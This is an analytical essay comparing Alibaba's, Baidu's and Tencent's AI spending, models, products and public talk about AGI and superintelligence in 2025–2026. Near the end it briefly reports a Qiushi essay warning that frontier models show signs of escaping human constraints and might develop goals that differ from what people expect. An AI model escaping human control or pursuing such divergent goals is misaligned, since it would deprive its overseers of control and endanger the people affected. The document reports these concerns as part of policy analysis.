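If ordinary customers will pay for Alibaba's spending, as Wu says they will, that spending is not evidence about AGI. He told investors that computing for AI was a fairly safe investment and that Alibaba could expect to recover its cost within three years.

Alibaba's accounts are consistent with Wu's claim. In the June quarter of 2026, its cloud segment made an adjusted profit of RMB 5.6 billion after depreciation, the charge for equipment losing value over time. Depreciation for the whole company was about RMB 11.8 billion. Even if all of it belonged to the cloud, the segment earned at most RMB 17.4 billion before depreciation, or about RMB 70 billion a year. That is more than the RMB 40 billion a year needed to recover, within three years, the RMB 120 billion that Alibaba spent in the four quarters to September 2025. But older equipment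 also produced some of the earnings, and recovering the RMB 118 billion spent in the two most recent quarters over three years will take another RMB 39 billion a year. The claim is plausible if demand stays strong, but much less so if prices for computing fall quickly.

His target for 2030 is more than $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers, at a profit margin of 20%. At the latest quarter's rate, the whole cloud segment brings in about $36 billion of revenue a year, including sales to other parts of Alibaba, so reaching $100 billion would take growth of at least 29% a year. That is ambitious, but the segment is currently growing much faster, and reaching the target doesn't require AGI.

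In the September quarter of 2026, Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 64%, while the segment's total revenue grew by 53%. Sales to the rest of Alibaba, including its own model laboratories, must therefore have grown more slowly. Those internal sales would probably have grown faster than outside sales if Wu were building data centres mainly to train models in pursuit of superintelligence. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Alibaba sets its internal prices and a laboratory could get more computing for the same money.

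Tencent's spending is harder to justify by current demand. Lau said its new infrastructure was mainly for starting businesses built around AI. The most successful of these so far, WorkBuddy, was earning revenue at a rate of about $500 million a year, while Tencent's capital expenditure in a single quarter was about $12 billion. Better advertising and growing demand from cloud customers cover some of the difference, but Tencent is betting more heavily than Alibaba on customers it doesn't yet have. This suggests that spending ahead of demand is a poor measure of a company's belief in AGI, since Tencent's leaders hardly mention AGI.

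Tencent's spending probably isn't a good measure of whether it expects AI to reach human intelligence, because it could invest the same amount in an assistant inside Weixin that never comes close. Mitchell expects spending to start falling after 2027. A company that expected AI to begin improving itself around then would have a reason to plan for more computing, since each additional processor might become more valuable. His forecast is therefore weak evidence that Tencent isn't planning for rapid self-improvement by 2028. Wu's forecast of positive cash flow in late 2028 is weaker evidence about his own company's plans, because revenue could catch up with spending even if spending doesn't fall.

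How Alibaba divides its scarce chips may be better evidence of Wu's belief in his roadmap to superintelligence than the company's total spending. In 2027 Alibaba will probably not have enough advanced chips for both its paying customers and the laboratory training the next Qwen models. It loses immediate rent on each chip it keeps for training. If Wu gives the laboratory a growing share while customers wait, he will be giving up that revenue for better models, which would be hard to explain by ordinary cloud demand. He might still be doing it to sell those models the following year, but it would be stronger evidence that he believes in the roadmap than building data centres that customers have already asked for.

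## What the three companies have built and how they organise AI work

### Alibaba's free models and the chips that run them

Alibaba gives away some of the models it trains on its scarce chips. In August 2026 it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, within three months of the previous version, according to Alibaba's June quarter results. Anyone may download the model, but few organisations have the hardware to run it. Even at one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes, so a user would need 30 of them just to load it. Most customers will have to rent the equipment, which suits Wu's plan to make Qwen the Android of AI and earn money from the cloud. But they can rent from Alibaba's competitors, so releasing the model doesn't guarantee Alibaba that income.

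Alibaba also designs its own AI processors, a line called Zhenwu, through its chip unit, T-Head. 饶 reports that in August Alibaba's cloud began renting out linked groups of the newest Zhenwu chip, the M890, and that these groups can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters. By then more than 650 outside customers had adopted Zhenwu chips through the cloud, in industries such as self-driving and finance. That count doesn't show how many chips each customer rents, or whether any of them train large models on the chips rather than just run finished ones. The next chip, the V900, should enter mass production in early 2027, according to 程 (2026) in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*.

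Alibaba's cloud AI products brought in RMB 17.9 billion in the September quarter of 2026, up from RMB 12.4 billion the quarter before. This revenue at least doubled from a year earlier for the thirteenth quarter in a row. AI products still made up only 29% of the cloud and chip segment's revenue and 44% of its growth since the previous quarter. The rest of the growth came from products that Alibaba doesn't label as AI, although customers may use some of them, such as general-purpose processors, to run agents.

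### The Qwen app and Wu's roadmap

Alibaba is spending heavily on a consumer app, which looks odd for a company whose chief executive talks about superintelligence. It released a public test version of the Qwen app in November 2025, two months after Wu's speech in Hangzhou, and says people downloaded it more than 10 million times in the first week. By August 2026, 250 million people had tried shopping or a similar service through the app's agent at least once, but that figure doesn't show how many came back. By November the app could help with more than 20 kinds of service, including travel and study.

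The app partly fits Wu's roadmap. An agent that finds and orders a kettle is a simple example of his second stage, autonomous action, and Alibaba told investors that feedback from real use helps it improve its models. Shopping also supplies the reward signal that Wu's carmaker example lacked. If customers return the kettle, developers learn within days that the recommendation was bad. But this feedback mostly improves a model's product recommendations, and Alibaba's self-improvement experiments in 2026 didn't need feedback from shoppers.

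A more ordinary motive, protecting advertising revenue, explains the app better. If people start asking an assistant what to buy instead of searching on Taobao, the assistant's owner can charge merchants for the attention they now buy from Alibaba. Alibaba's customer management revenue, which includes this advertising, fell 7% from a year earlier to RMB 82.5 billion in the June quarter of 2026, though it would have grown 1% without the accounting effect of a new programme. Alibaba would have good reason to build its own shopping agent even if Wu expected no further progress in AI.

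The Qwen app is also expensive to run. Revenue at AI Labs and Applications, the segment that contains it, rose 51% from a year earlier to RMB 4.4 billion in the September quarter, while the segment's loss roughly tripled to RMB 10.5 billion. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI capabilities and the rising cost of running the app. An AI app uses computing power for every answer, so a free one can lose more money as it becomes more popular.

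The spending on the app makes the contrast between the companies less sharp, but they still differ. In February 2025 Wu listed applications among Alibaba's three areas of investment, and he never proposed pursuing AGI instead of them.

### Lin Junyang's departure and the new structure

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Qwen and its best-known researcher abroad, announced on X in March 2026 that he was stepping down, without giving a reason. Wu accepted the resignation in a letter to staff, promised that Alibaba would keep releasing open models, and set up a group, with himself as a member, to direct the company's resources towards foundation models. Later that month Alibaba put its model laboratory and several AI product teams into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, which Wu led.

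Press reports linked Lin's departure to changes in how the Qwen team was organised. That is plausible, but researchers of his standing often get attractive offers, and one resignation is weak evidence that Alibaba had turned away from research. The company kept its promise at least through August, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and in September it introduced another large model, Qwen4-Max. The releases didn't slow down, but both models probably drew on work that Lin's team had done before he left, so any lasting damage would show up later.

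In the June quarter, Alibaba combined T-Head with the cloud business and moved the laboratories, the Qwen app and QwenWork out of "All Others", a category that also contained its film and games businesses. Outsiders can now see the combined losses of the laboratories and apps.

The grouping makes sense if the laboratory's main job is to improve Alibaba's products. QwenWork, for example, reaches customers through DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging app, and its second version is meant for whole teams instead of individuals. A laboratory devoted only to superintelligence would have less reason to be grouped with it. But Wu controls the laboratory personally, so he can protect it somewhat by overruling product managers who want its researchers to work on short-term features.

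### Baidu's models: open, then closed again at the top

Baidu's Robin Li used to be one of the strongest defenders of closed models, and in April 2024 he predicted that open models would fall further behind. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a strong free model, which made it much harder to charge for an ordinary one. Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family on 30 June 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use.

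The change was only partial, because Baidu kept the weights private when it launched Ernie 5.0, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, in November 2025. Giving away the older model and selling access to the newer one fits Li's view of the market fairly well. If most models are becoming interchangeable, a company loses little by giving one away, and it may win developers who later pay for something else.

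Ernie 5.0's size is harder to reconcile with putting applications first. It has as many parameters as the model Alibaba released nine months later. Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, but training a model that large is expensive, and Baidu could have built its products on another developer's open-weight model. That month Baidu also split its model research into two departments, one for foundation models and one for models tuned to particular products. Both heads reported to Li, who evidently considered foundation models important enough to supervise himself, though he gave applied models the same status.

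Li objected to companies duplicating each other's models, but he never said that Baidu should not train its own. Search and live-video selling need models that run cheaply at a very large scale, and a company can adapt its own model more freely. Ernie makes Baidu look less cautious, because it shows that Li wanted the company to keep up with the best laboratories even though he doubted the direction they were taking.

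### Chips, robotaxis and a "self-evolving" agent

Baidu began work on chips and driverless taxis long before the argument about AGI. It opened its Apollo self-driving platform in 2017 and announced its first Kunlun AI chip in 2018. Both needed years of spending before they could earn much, so "applications first" has never limited Baidu to projects with quick returns.

Kunlunxin, the subsidiary that designs the chips, has moved towards chips for larger models. In April 2025 Li presented a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun chips that could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That November Baidu announced the M100, mainly for running models, and the M300, for training them as well. In January 2026 it announced that Kunlunxin had applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Li had complained to Time in November that chips capture most of the AI industry's value, an awkward complaint given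 that Baidu owns a company that benefits from this imbalance. Owning Kunlunxin may also protect Baidu, since the chip business should do well if Li is right.

Baidu's Apollo Go gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as a year earlier. The robotaxis are an application in Li's sense, because passengers pay for a result and don't care which model is driving. They also come closer than a shopping agent to the route to self-iteration that Wu described. A driverless car observes the physical world, acts in it, and records what happens next, such as a sudden stop or a call for remote help. By Wu's theory, Baidu was therefore running one of the better experiments, although its chief executive was more doubtful about AGI. But nobody has shown that learning to drive more smoothly helps a model to improve itself.

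Baidu introduced Famou in November 2025 as a "self-evolving" agent. A customer gives Famou a problem with a measurable goal, such as finding the delivery schedule with the shortest total distance. The agent writes many candidate programs, scores them, and makes new versions of the best ones, repeating this until the scores stop improving. Famou improves the solution to the customer's problem but doesn't change the model that writes the programs, whereas Alibaba's self-improvement runs changed the model itself. Famou is evidence that Baidu works on automated search, but not that anyone there expects a machine to redesign itself.

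Baidu also depends more on AI for its income than Alibaba does. AI made up 53% of Baidu's revenue outside video streaming in the third quarter of 2026, or about RMB 13 billion, which was 43% of its total revenue. Alibaba's RMB 17.9 billion from AI products was less than 7% of its total revenue. Baidu uses a much broader category of AI revenue, but no plausible adjustment for this would make Alibaba the more dependent company. Li therefore needs paying AI customers more urgently than Wu does.

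### Tencent's change from borrowing a model to building one

In February 2025 Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 model to its chatbot, Yuanbao, alongside its own Hunyuan. WeChat also adopted DeepSeek's technology that year. This was consistent with Ma's light bulb argument, since Tencent could use another company's better model almost at once. By September, Yuanbao had 32 million monthly users and ranked third among Chinese chatbots, behind ByteDance's Doubao and DeepSeek's own app, according to Parameter's *tencent stock gaming and ai propel earnings past wall street expectations*. Adding R1 got Yuanbao into the leading group but gave people little reason to prefer it to DeepSeek's free app.

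Tencent then began rebuilding its own research. In its November 2025 results, Ma announced that the company was "upgrading the team and architecture" of Hunyuan, as Yicai Global reported. In December Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist, reporting to Lau, and put him in charge of the departments for language models and AI infrastructure. Yao later spoke of building a long-term AGI organisation, an aim that Tencent's other leaders rarely mention.

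Tencent's research and development spending rose 42% in a year, from RMB 22.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to about RMB 32.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The total covers all of its research and development, including games, but Tencent attributed the increase to its Hy models, AI in Weixin, and AI features in other products.

Hy3, the first main result, came out in full in July 2026. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Six Months Ended* (2026) describes it as a "stepping-stone" towards models with state-of-the-art capabilities, an admission that Hy3 wasn't one. Hy4 followed on 4 November. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months. For Hy4, Tencent kept the same number of parameters as in the preview version, trained the model for longer and added image understanding. Its hallucination rate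 fell from 12.95% to 7.2%.

Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on 6 November 2026 in Agent Arena, an outside ranking of how well models carry out tasks for users. It was also the highest-ranked open model in the world at its release. This is impressive for a company that had borrowed DeepSeek's model less than two years earlier. But Tencent chose the ranking and the date, two days after the launch, and didn't report the size of the lead or the positions of Qwen4-Max and Ernie. Alibaba has quoted a different test, the Artificial Analysis index, which gave Qwen3.8-Max 45 points after its self-improvement run. Scores from different tests don't show which company has the better model, but the Agent Arena result makes it hard to argue that Tencent is still far behind in China.

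### WorkBuddy and Xiaowei

Tencent kept using other companies' models after its own improved. WorkBuddy, its workplace agent, lets users choose among many models, and Lau said it had become the largest customer of almost all of China's open-weight models, according to 卫夕指北. Offering this choice protects Tencent if a competitor releases a better model. It also means Tencent pays some of its competitors, which gives it a commercial reason to move users to Hy4 whether or not it wants to build AGI.

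The reason is stronger because agents use so many tokens. Tencent reports that WorkBuddy's more than 10 million daily users consume over 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 10 million each. That is far more text than a person could read, but an agent typically processes its instructions and earlier steps again each time it acts. Revenue of $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day, so Tencent was earning only about 1.4 cents per million tokens, partly because a free offer ran until 15 November. Still, a product that earns so little per token depends on very cheap models.

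Tencent released a smaller model, Hy4 flash, in the week of 16 November. It has 224 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computing. On Tencent's internal test of office tasks, it cost one-twentieth as much per task as Hy4 and one-thirteenth as much as the Hy4 preview. These figures imply that the full Hy4 costs about 50% more per task than its preview did, so some of the improvement probably came from extra computing. 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, Tencent's public relations director, announced that Hy4 flash was open source. Tencent was now giving away models, as Alibaba does.

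Xiaowei, the agent inside Weixin, uses a separate model called WeLM, which Tencent built to protect users' privacy, handle tasks specific to Weixin and keep running costs low. A general model that was best at mathematics wouldn't necessarily be best for any of these purposes. Tencent was testing Xiaowei with a small group in the summer of 2026. On 18 November, Zhang announced that it had 30 million daily users, which is about 2% of Weixin's monthly accounts. The growth reflects Tencent's choices as well as demand, because Tencent decides who can join the test. Tencent was also connecting Xiaowei more closely to mini programs and Weixin's shops so that people could buy things through it, which puts it in direct competition with the Qwen app.

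### Similar losses at Alibaba and Tencent

By late 2026 Alibaba and Tencent had built very similar products. Each had its own large model, open-weight releases, a workplace agent and a consumer agent that could shop. They were also losing similar amounts on these products. Tencent reports its operating profit with and without "new AI products", mainly the Hy models, Yuanbao, Xiaowei, WorkBuddy and a coding tool called CodeBuddy. The difference is roughly comparable to the loss at Alibaba's AI Labs and Applications.

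| | Apr–Jun 2026 loss, RMB billion | Share of company revenue | Jul–Sep 2026 loss, RMB billion | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, AI Labs and Applications | 13.9 | 5.2% | 10.5 | 3.9% |
| Tencent, new AI products | 10.5 | 5.1% | 15.2 | 7.3% |

Over the six months, Alibaba lost RMB 24.4 billion and Tencent RMB 25.7 billion. The small gap between these totals is not meaningful, because the companies use different adjusted measures of profit and each sets how much its AI teams pay the rest of the company for computing. The change over time is more informative. Alibaba's loss shrank, while Tencent's grew by almost half in one quarter.

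This mismatch undermines the contrast between Alibaba and Tencent, at least as a description of what they were doing in the second half of 2026. In early 2025, Tencent was using DeepSeek's model while Wu was calling AGI Alibaba's primary objective, so it was reasonable to describe Tencent as patient and Alibaba as ambitious. Eighteen months later, it would be hard to tell from their models, products and losses alone which company's chief executive had given the speech about superintelligence.

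The companies still differed in the research they publicised. At its main conference in September 2026, Alibaba presented a model that had spent more than a month improving itself, an ability with no obvious use to shoppers or office workers. Tencent presented its new models two months later and emphasised their success at office tasks and the low cost of each task.

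## Explanations of the contrast: business, belief, policy and audience

By late 2026 Alibaba and Tencent had similar products and losses, so their products don't explain why Eddie Wu talks about superintelligence while Tencent's leaders hardly mention AGI. Baidu's Robin Li has talked about AGI mainly to doubt it.

An executive may say what helps his company sell, what he actually expects, what fits government policy, or what suits his audience. These four explanations are all plausible and could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

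| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Sellers of computing power forecast vast demand for AI, while sellers of advertising and games talk about features | A cloud company that plays down AGI |
| Belief | An executive says much the same to everyone, and his senior researchers broadly agree | Researchers who are more cautious than an ambitious boss, or the reverse |
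| Policy | All three companies sound alike and change their tone when official texts change | Differences that began before a policy and continued after it |
| Audience | One person, or one company, talks differently to different listeners | A message that stays the same everywhere |

### Business: who gains from forecasting vast demand

Wu had a strong commercial reason to talk about the future of computing in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Alibaba's AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Hits Profit* (2025) reports that in the quarter that ended six days after his speech, Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% while total revenue grew 5%, and net income halved as the company spent on consumer subsidies and data centres. A forecast of enormous demand encourages customers to sign up early and gives shareholders a reason to accept lower profits.

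At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, explained by video link why a stronger model is worth more to some companies than to others. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) provides an abridged translation. Yao said that most consumers don't need a very strong model most of the time, and that many people in China use a chatbot as a better search engine. Businesses have more use for a strong model, and he gave the example of an employee with ten tasks a day. The best model can do eight or nine and a weaker one five or six, but the employee doesn't know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, so she has to spend time checking its work.

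If Yao is right, a company that rents models to businesses gains more from advancing the state of the art than one whose main products are a messaging app and games. That fits Alibaba and Tencent fairly well. It also fits the greater urgency Tencent's leaders expressed in 2026, as use of WorkBuddy, their product for office work, grew quickly. But they also thought they had started late, which would be enough to explain their urgency whatever the company sold.

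Baidu is harder to explain because, like Alibaba, it rents out computing power and designs AI chips, yet Li doesn't talk like Wu. Size may be part of the reason. Wu forecast a world with only five or six giant cloud platforms, and Baidu, with an eighth of Alibaba's revenue, has little to gain from persuading customers that he is right. Baidu does better if customers think that models are mostly interchangeable and that companies need help getting results from them, which is close to what Li says. His advice also addresses the complaint of many companies in 2026 that AI hasn't raised their profits.

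This makes the business explanation fit Baidu, but if talk of superintelligence and talk of practical results can both sell cloud services, the explanation would fit almost anything a cloud company might say.

The business explanation also fits the timing poorly. By his own account, Li was already urging people towards applications in early 2023, when excitement about models would have helped Baidu more than at any time since. But Baidu already has its own model, so telling competitors not to waste money on theirs also serves its interests.

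### Belief: what the model builders said in January 2026

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was on a panel with Yao at the same Beijing summit, so comparing their remarks is one way to test the belief explanation. If Alibaba talks about superintelligence because its people expect more from AI than Tencent's do, Lin should have sounded more ambitious than Yao.

The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Yao called the probability "quite high". He said that Chinese teams could quickly copy anything that had been shown to work and often improve on it, as they had with electric cars. Lin put it at 20% and said that even this was very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports his answer as less than 20%, which is slightly more pessimistic than the transcript.

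Their answers are about China's position relative to the United States, so they aren't timeline claims about AGI. Somebody could give China a low chance because they expect an American company to build AGI in 2028. Both men also talked about the pace of progress, and mostly agreed. Lin said that the technology was developing linearly and that people only experienced it as a series of breakthroughs. Yao thought AI that learns by itself had already begun to appear, citing Claude, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. He still expected "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap".

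Neither view much resembles the last stage of Wu's roadmap, in which progress speeds up beyond what people can imagine. Lin shared Wu's interest in the physical world, though. He pointed out that AI for drug development still has to wait for laboratory experiments, and hoped that AI would one day direct robots to run them. He expected this to become more interesting over three to five years, while Wu's speech gave no timeline that specific.

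Lin and Yao also disagreed more about the odds than about the obstacles. Yao listed China's difficulty in making lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, along with weak demand from Chinese businesses and Chinese researchers' preference for safe problems. He said these researchers would readily take on a problem that someone had already solved, but hesitated over long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knew whether a solution existed.

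Lin's main worry was computing power. He said American computing capacity might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that American laboratories put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. At Alibaba, "just fulfilling delivery requirements" used most of his team's computing power.

The gap in research computing can therefore be wider than the gap in total computing. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of computing and uses 50 for research, while a Chinese one has 5 units and uses 4 to serve customers, leaving 1 for research. The Chinese laboratory has a twentieth of the American one's total computing but a fiftieth of its research computing.

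Lin's remark is also some evidence about Wu's priorities. Less than four months after the speech about superintelligence, Alibaba seems to have put customers and existing products ahead of the next generation of models when it allocated its chips. "Delivery" is vague, and could include preparing new Qwen models for release. Alibaba also found computing power for its self-improvement runs later that year. Still, the January account fits a cloud company with many customers better than a laboratory racing to ASI.

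Belief explains Li's statements better than it explains Wu's. For more than three years, Li has told French, American and Chinese audiences that applications come first. He has also said things that could hurt Baidu, such as warning of an AI bubble when the company depends heavily on AI for its revenue. People rarely say such things only to please investors. Tencent's position needs less explanation, since Yao was comfortable discussing self-learning AI and his colleagues in management didn't bring it up.

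### Policy: "AI Plus" and what came after it

All three companies work under a government that wants AI in wide use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its main policy on this, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called "AI Plus". The policy tells ministries and local governments to bring AI into six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation.

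China's AI+ policy sets targets for the use of AI, with a penetration rate for "smart terminal devices" and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It is unclear from the text what the percentages are a share of. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach the targets without any model better than those of 2025. The policy doesn't mention AGI, and Gong Ke, a Chinese AI policy scholar, told a session in January 2026 that the plan emphasises diffusion and adoption over AGI, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026).

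The AI Plus policy can't explain the contrast by itself, because it applies to all three companies. The dates don't fit either, since Li and Pony Ma were talking about applications and patience in 2023, two years before the policy, and Wu gave his superintelligence speech 29 days after the government published it. If officials had wanted technology companies to avoid the subject, Alibaba would have been taking an odd risk by raising it at its biggest event of the year.

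Policy may have influenced the companies' wording more than their positions. AI Plus encourages companies to build AI into their organisational structures and make experts' knowledge reusable. Li's advice in November 2026 about the "intelligent organisation" is nearly the same. Much of Wu's programme also fits the policy, which supports very large computing clusters, cloud computing, agents and open-source models. Both men could present their plans as carrying out AI Plus, and only the superintelligence in Wu's speech goes beyond it.

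China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes a line about exploring paths to 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A piece in the newsletter High Capacity, copied on the website Personal Learnings, argues that the few earlier official texts to use the term seem to have meant general-purpose AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks this reading doesn't fit the new plan, which mentions "general-purpose large models" separately and so appears to treat AGI as something else.

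That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a planner could use one phrase for a field of research and the other for its products, and mean "general-purpose" both times. Qian also notes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near or decisive.

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*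 (jacquesthibs, 2026). Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the phrase translated here as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, and some people may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Most of the essay is about other problems, including deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. It gives no date for an intelligence explosion and doesn't propose that anyone slow down. It recommends faster governance, with better monitoring and emergency response, firm red lines, and reasonable room for companies to experiment.

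Even so, the essay treats one of Wu's goals as a danger. It says AI is hard to govern partly because it can improve by "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代), a term nearly the same as Wu's name for his third stage (自我迭代).

Officials had sounded less worried two months earlier, when China rejected American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a news report from the same week as the column, describes policymakers as already preparing for some of the same risks. Beijing can take the risk seriously at home while objecting to American companies' warnings, which might lead to new restrictions on China.

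If policy strongly shapes what the three companies say, their leaders should talk more about human control after the Qiushi essay. It is too early to tell whether they will. In the last two weeks of November, after the essay came out, Li, Wu and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, spoke mostly about profits, products and chips, but they had probably prepared much of this before it was published.

### Research on whether China is racing to AGI

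Outside researchers disagree about how far Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, partly because they study different people. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that the companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. It says that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, and names Wu and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as exceptions. On this view, Alibaba's behaviour needs explaining, while Tencent's and Baidu's is typical of Chinese companies.

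ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, about whether China's policymakers are committed to AGI, whether its laboratories think AGI is close, and whether investors are putting serious money into it. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Comprehensive up to date resources*, includes the judgment that the Skeptic has the better case, especially on government policy, because there is no clear sign that senior officials expect AGI soon and no central project to build it. The debate format lays out the arguments well but doesn't show how common either view is.

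*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the sceptical view, which is that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, and that some of the people who warn about China benefit from the warnings.

The other side has evidence from research organisations. An older study, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, describes work at about 30 of them and concludes that China sees this research as moving towards general AI. Qian's essay compares policy documents with public statements by company founders and scientists. She finds that many of them name AGI as their goal and share the idea that AI could reach it by acting in the physical world through robots and learning from the results. American laboratories more often expect AI to speed up its own development by writing code.

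Qian thinks the chip shortage helps explain the difference, because a theory in which robots and factories matter most suits a country with many factories and limited computing power. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also describes an industry working around its computing limits. Three of its contributors had attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

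Qian uses Wu as an example, and his September 2025 speech fits her description in its emphasis on raw data from the physical world. The rest of his position fits poorly. He wants far more computing, which his company sells, and Alibaba's self-improvement runs in 2026 took place entirely in software, much as they might have at an American laboratory. Chip shortages may encourage some researchers to prefer theories that need less computing, but they haven't had that effect on Wu.

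Qian's most useful finding for comparing the three companies is that AI developers' language often doesn't match their work. The AI company MiniMax, which its Chinese competitors see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that found more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither described this as recursive self-improvement. People also use such terms where no such research is happening. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about the hype, and treats AGI in that setting as a business buzzword. A company's use of such terms is therefore a poor guide to its research, which makes Tencent's silence less informative and Wu's speech a little less impressive.

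By November 2026, people at leading Chinese laboratories were discussing self-improvement openly. Tencent's chief AI scientist called it "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports, and the AI company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly take AGI seriously, but not ASI. If so, Wu is still unusual, but now mainly in how far ahead he is willing to talk.

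### Audience: investors, developers and foreigners

Each company's tone varies with its audience. Wu was most expansive at Alibaba's developer conference in both 2025 and 2026. In the second half of 2026, he talked to analysts about market share, chips and recovering the cost of equipment. He did tell analysts that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective, but he was justifying a large increase in spending.

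Li made his best-known comments on AGI to foreign audiences, at a conference in Paris and in an interview with Time. In China he has mostly talked about applications and organisations. He may have wanted to seem moderate abroad, but a simpler possibility is that foreigners ask about AGI more often.

Tencent shows the effect most clearly. In January 2026, Yao discussed self-learning AI with fellow researchers. He said that when he worked in Silicon Valley, he had called autonomous learning the most important part of ASI on the first slide of his talks. Two months later, Lau talked to investors about advertising, games and cloud profits. A reader who knew only Yao's remarks might think Tencent's position was quite close to Alibaba's.

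Investors seemed to like Wu's 2025 speech. Alibaba's shares closed 9.2% higher in Hong Kong that day, at HK$174, according to Yicai's *Alibaba’s Stock Jumps After Chinese Tech Titan Shares AI Advances*. In New York, they rose as much as 10.5% on the same news and finished up 8.2%, their highest close since October 2021, according to Li_Dan (2025) in *Alibaba Stock Surges Over 8% on Spending Boost and AI Partnership*.

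It is much less clear that superintelligence caused the rise. On the same day, Alibaba said it would spend more than the RMB 380 billion already pledged, released its largest model yet and announced a partnership with Nvidia. Any of these could have moved the shares. *Alibaba gains $50 billion value after AI progress fuels rally* (Hsu and Ding, 2025) reports that the shares had gained more than 19% about three weeks earlier, after Alibaba reported 26% growth in cloud sales and AI product revenue that had at least doubled. Investors reacted about twice as strongly to this evidence of paying customers as to the speech and the day's other news combined.

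Wu may also have been speaking to foreign investors who had stopped buying Chinese shares. Semafor's *Alibaba shares soar on AI spending boost* (2025) calls talk of superintelligence "rare" for a Chinese technology company, and cites Bloomberg's view that the AI plans of companies such as Alibaba and Baidu could revive foreign investors' interest after years of retreat from China. If Wu wanted to attract them, he had a good reason to use the word "superintelligence", which American fund managers would already have known from Silicon Valley, even though most of what Alibaba was selling could be described as better cloud software.

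Audience does not fully explain the contrast, because Li and Ma also have shareholders who would welcome a 9% rise, yet neither has promised them superintelligence. Audience helps explain when Wu talks about superintelligence, but business and belief better explain why he does and Li and Ma don't.

### Safety in the three companies' statements

Wu did not discuss controlling AI in his 2025 speech, although someone who expects AI to redesign itself has more reason than most to worry about it. Li mostly wanted faster progress and regulators who wouldn't hold it back. Tencent's leaders have said the most on the subject, but little beyond Ma's warning of "huge pain" and a line about human control in the November 2026 staff notes.

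Wu's silence about the risks of superintelligence is weak evidence against the belief explanation. Someone who thought superintelligence was coming soon would probably mention the risks, unless he was very confident it would be safe or thought a sales conference was the wrong place to raise them.

Leaders of American laboratories have published long essays on what could go wrong with AI. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, concludes that Chinese leaders don't write anything similar. This informal comparison covers only what chief executives publish, so it can't show whether their engineers test models for dangerous behaviour. Lin mentioned at the January summit that his team supplies Alibaba's cloud customers with guardrails, software that blocks unwanted requests and answers. This safety work protects customers from misuse and embarrassment,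 but it wouldn't restrain a system that was rewriting itself.

The subject isn't off limits in China either. In 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviewed the AI researcher Zeng Yi about superintelligence. Zeng said that training models on human feedback, a common way to make them behave well, would very likely fail for a superintelligent system, and that it would be better to slow down slightly and build solid safety foundations (People's Daily (2026)). Since the party's own newspaper printed this, fear of the authorities probably doesn't explain why Wu and Li don't discuss the problem.

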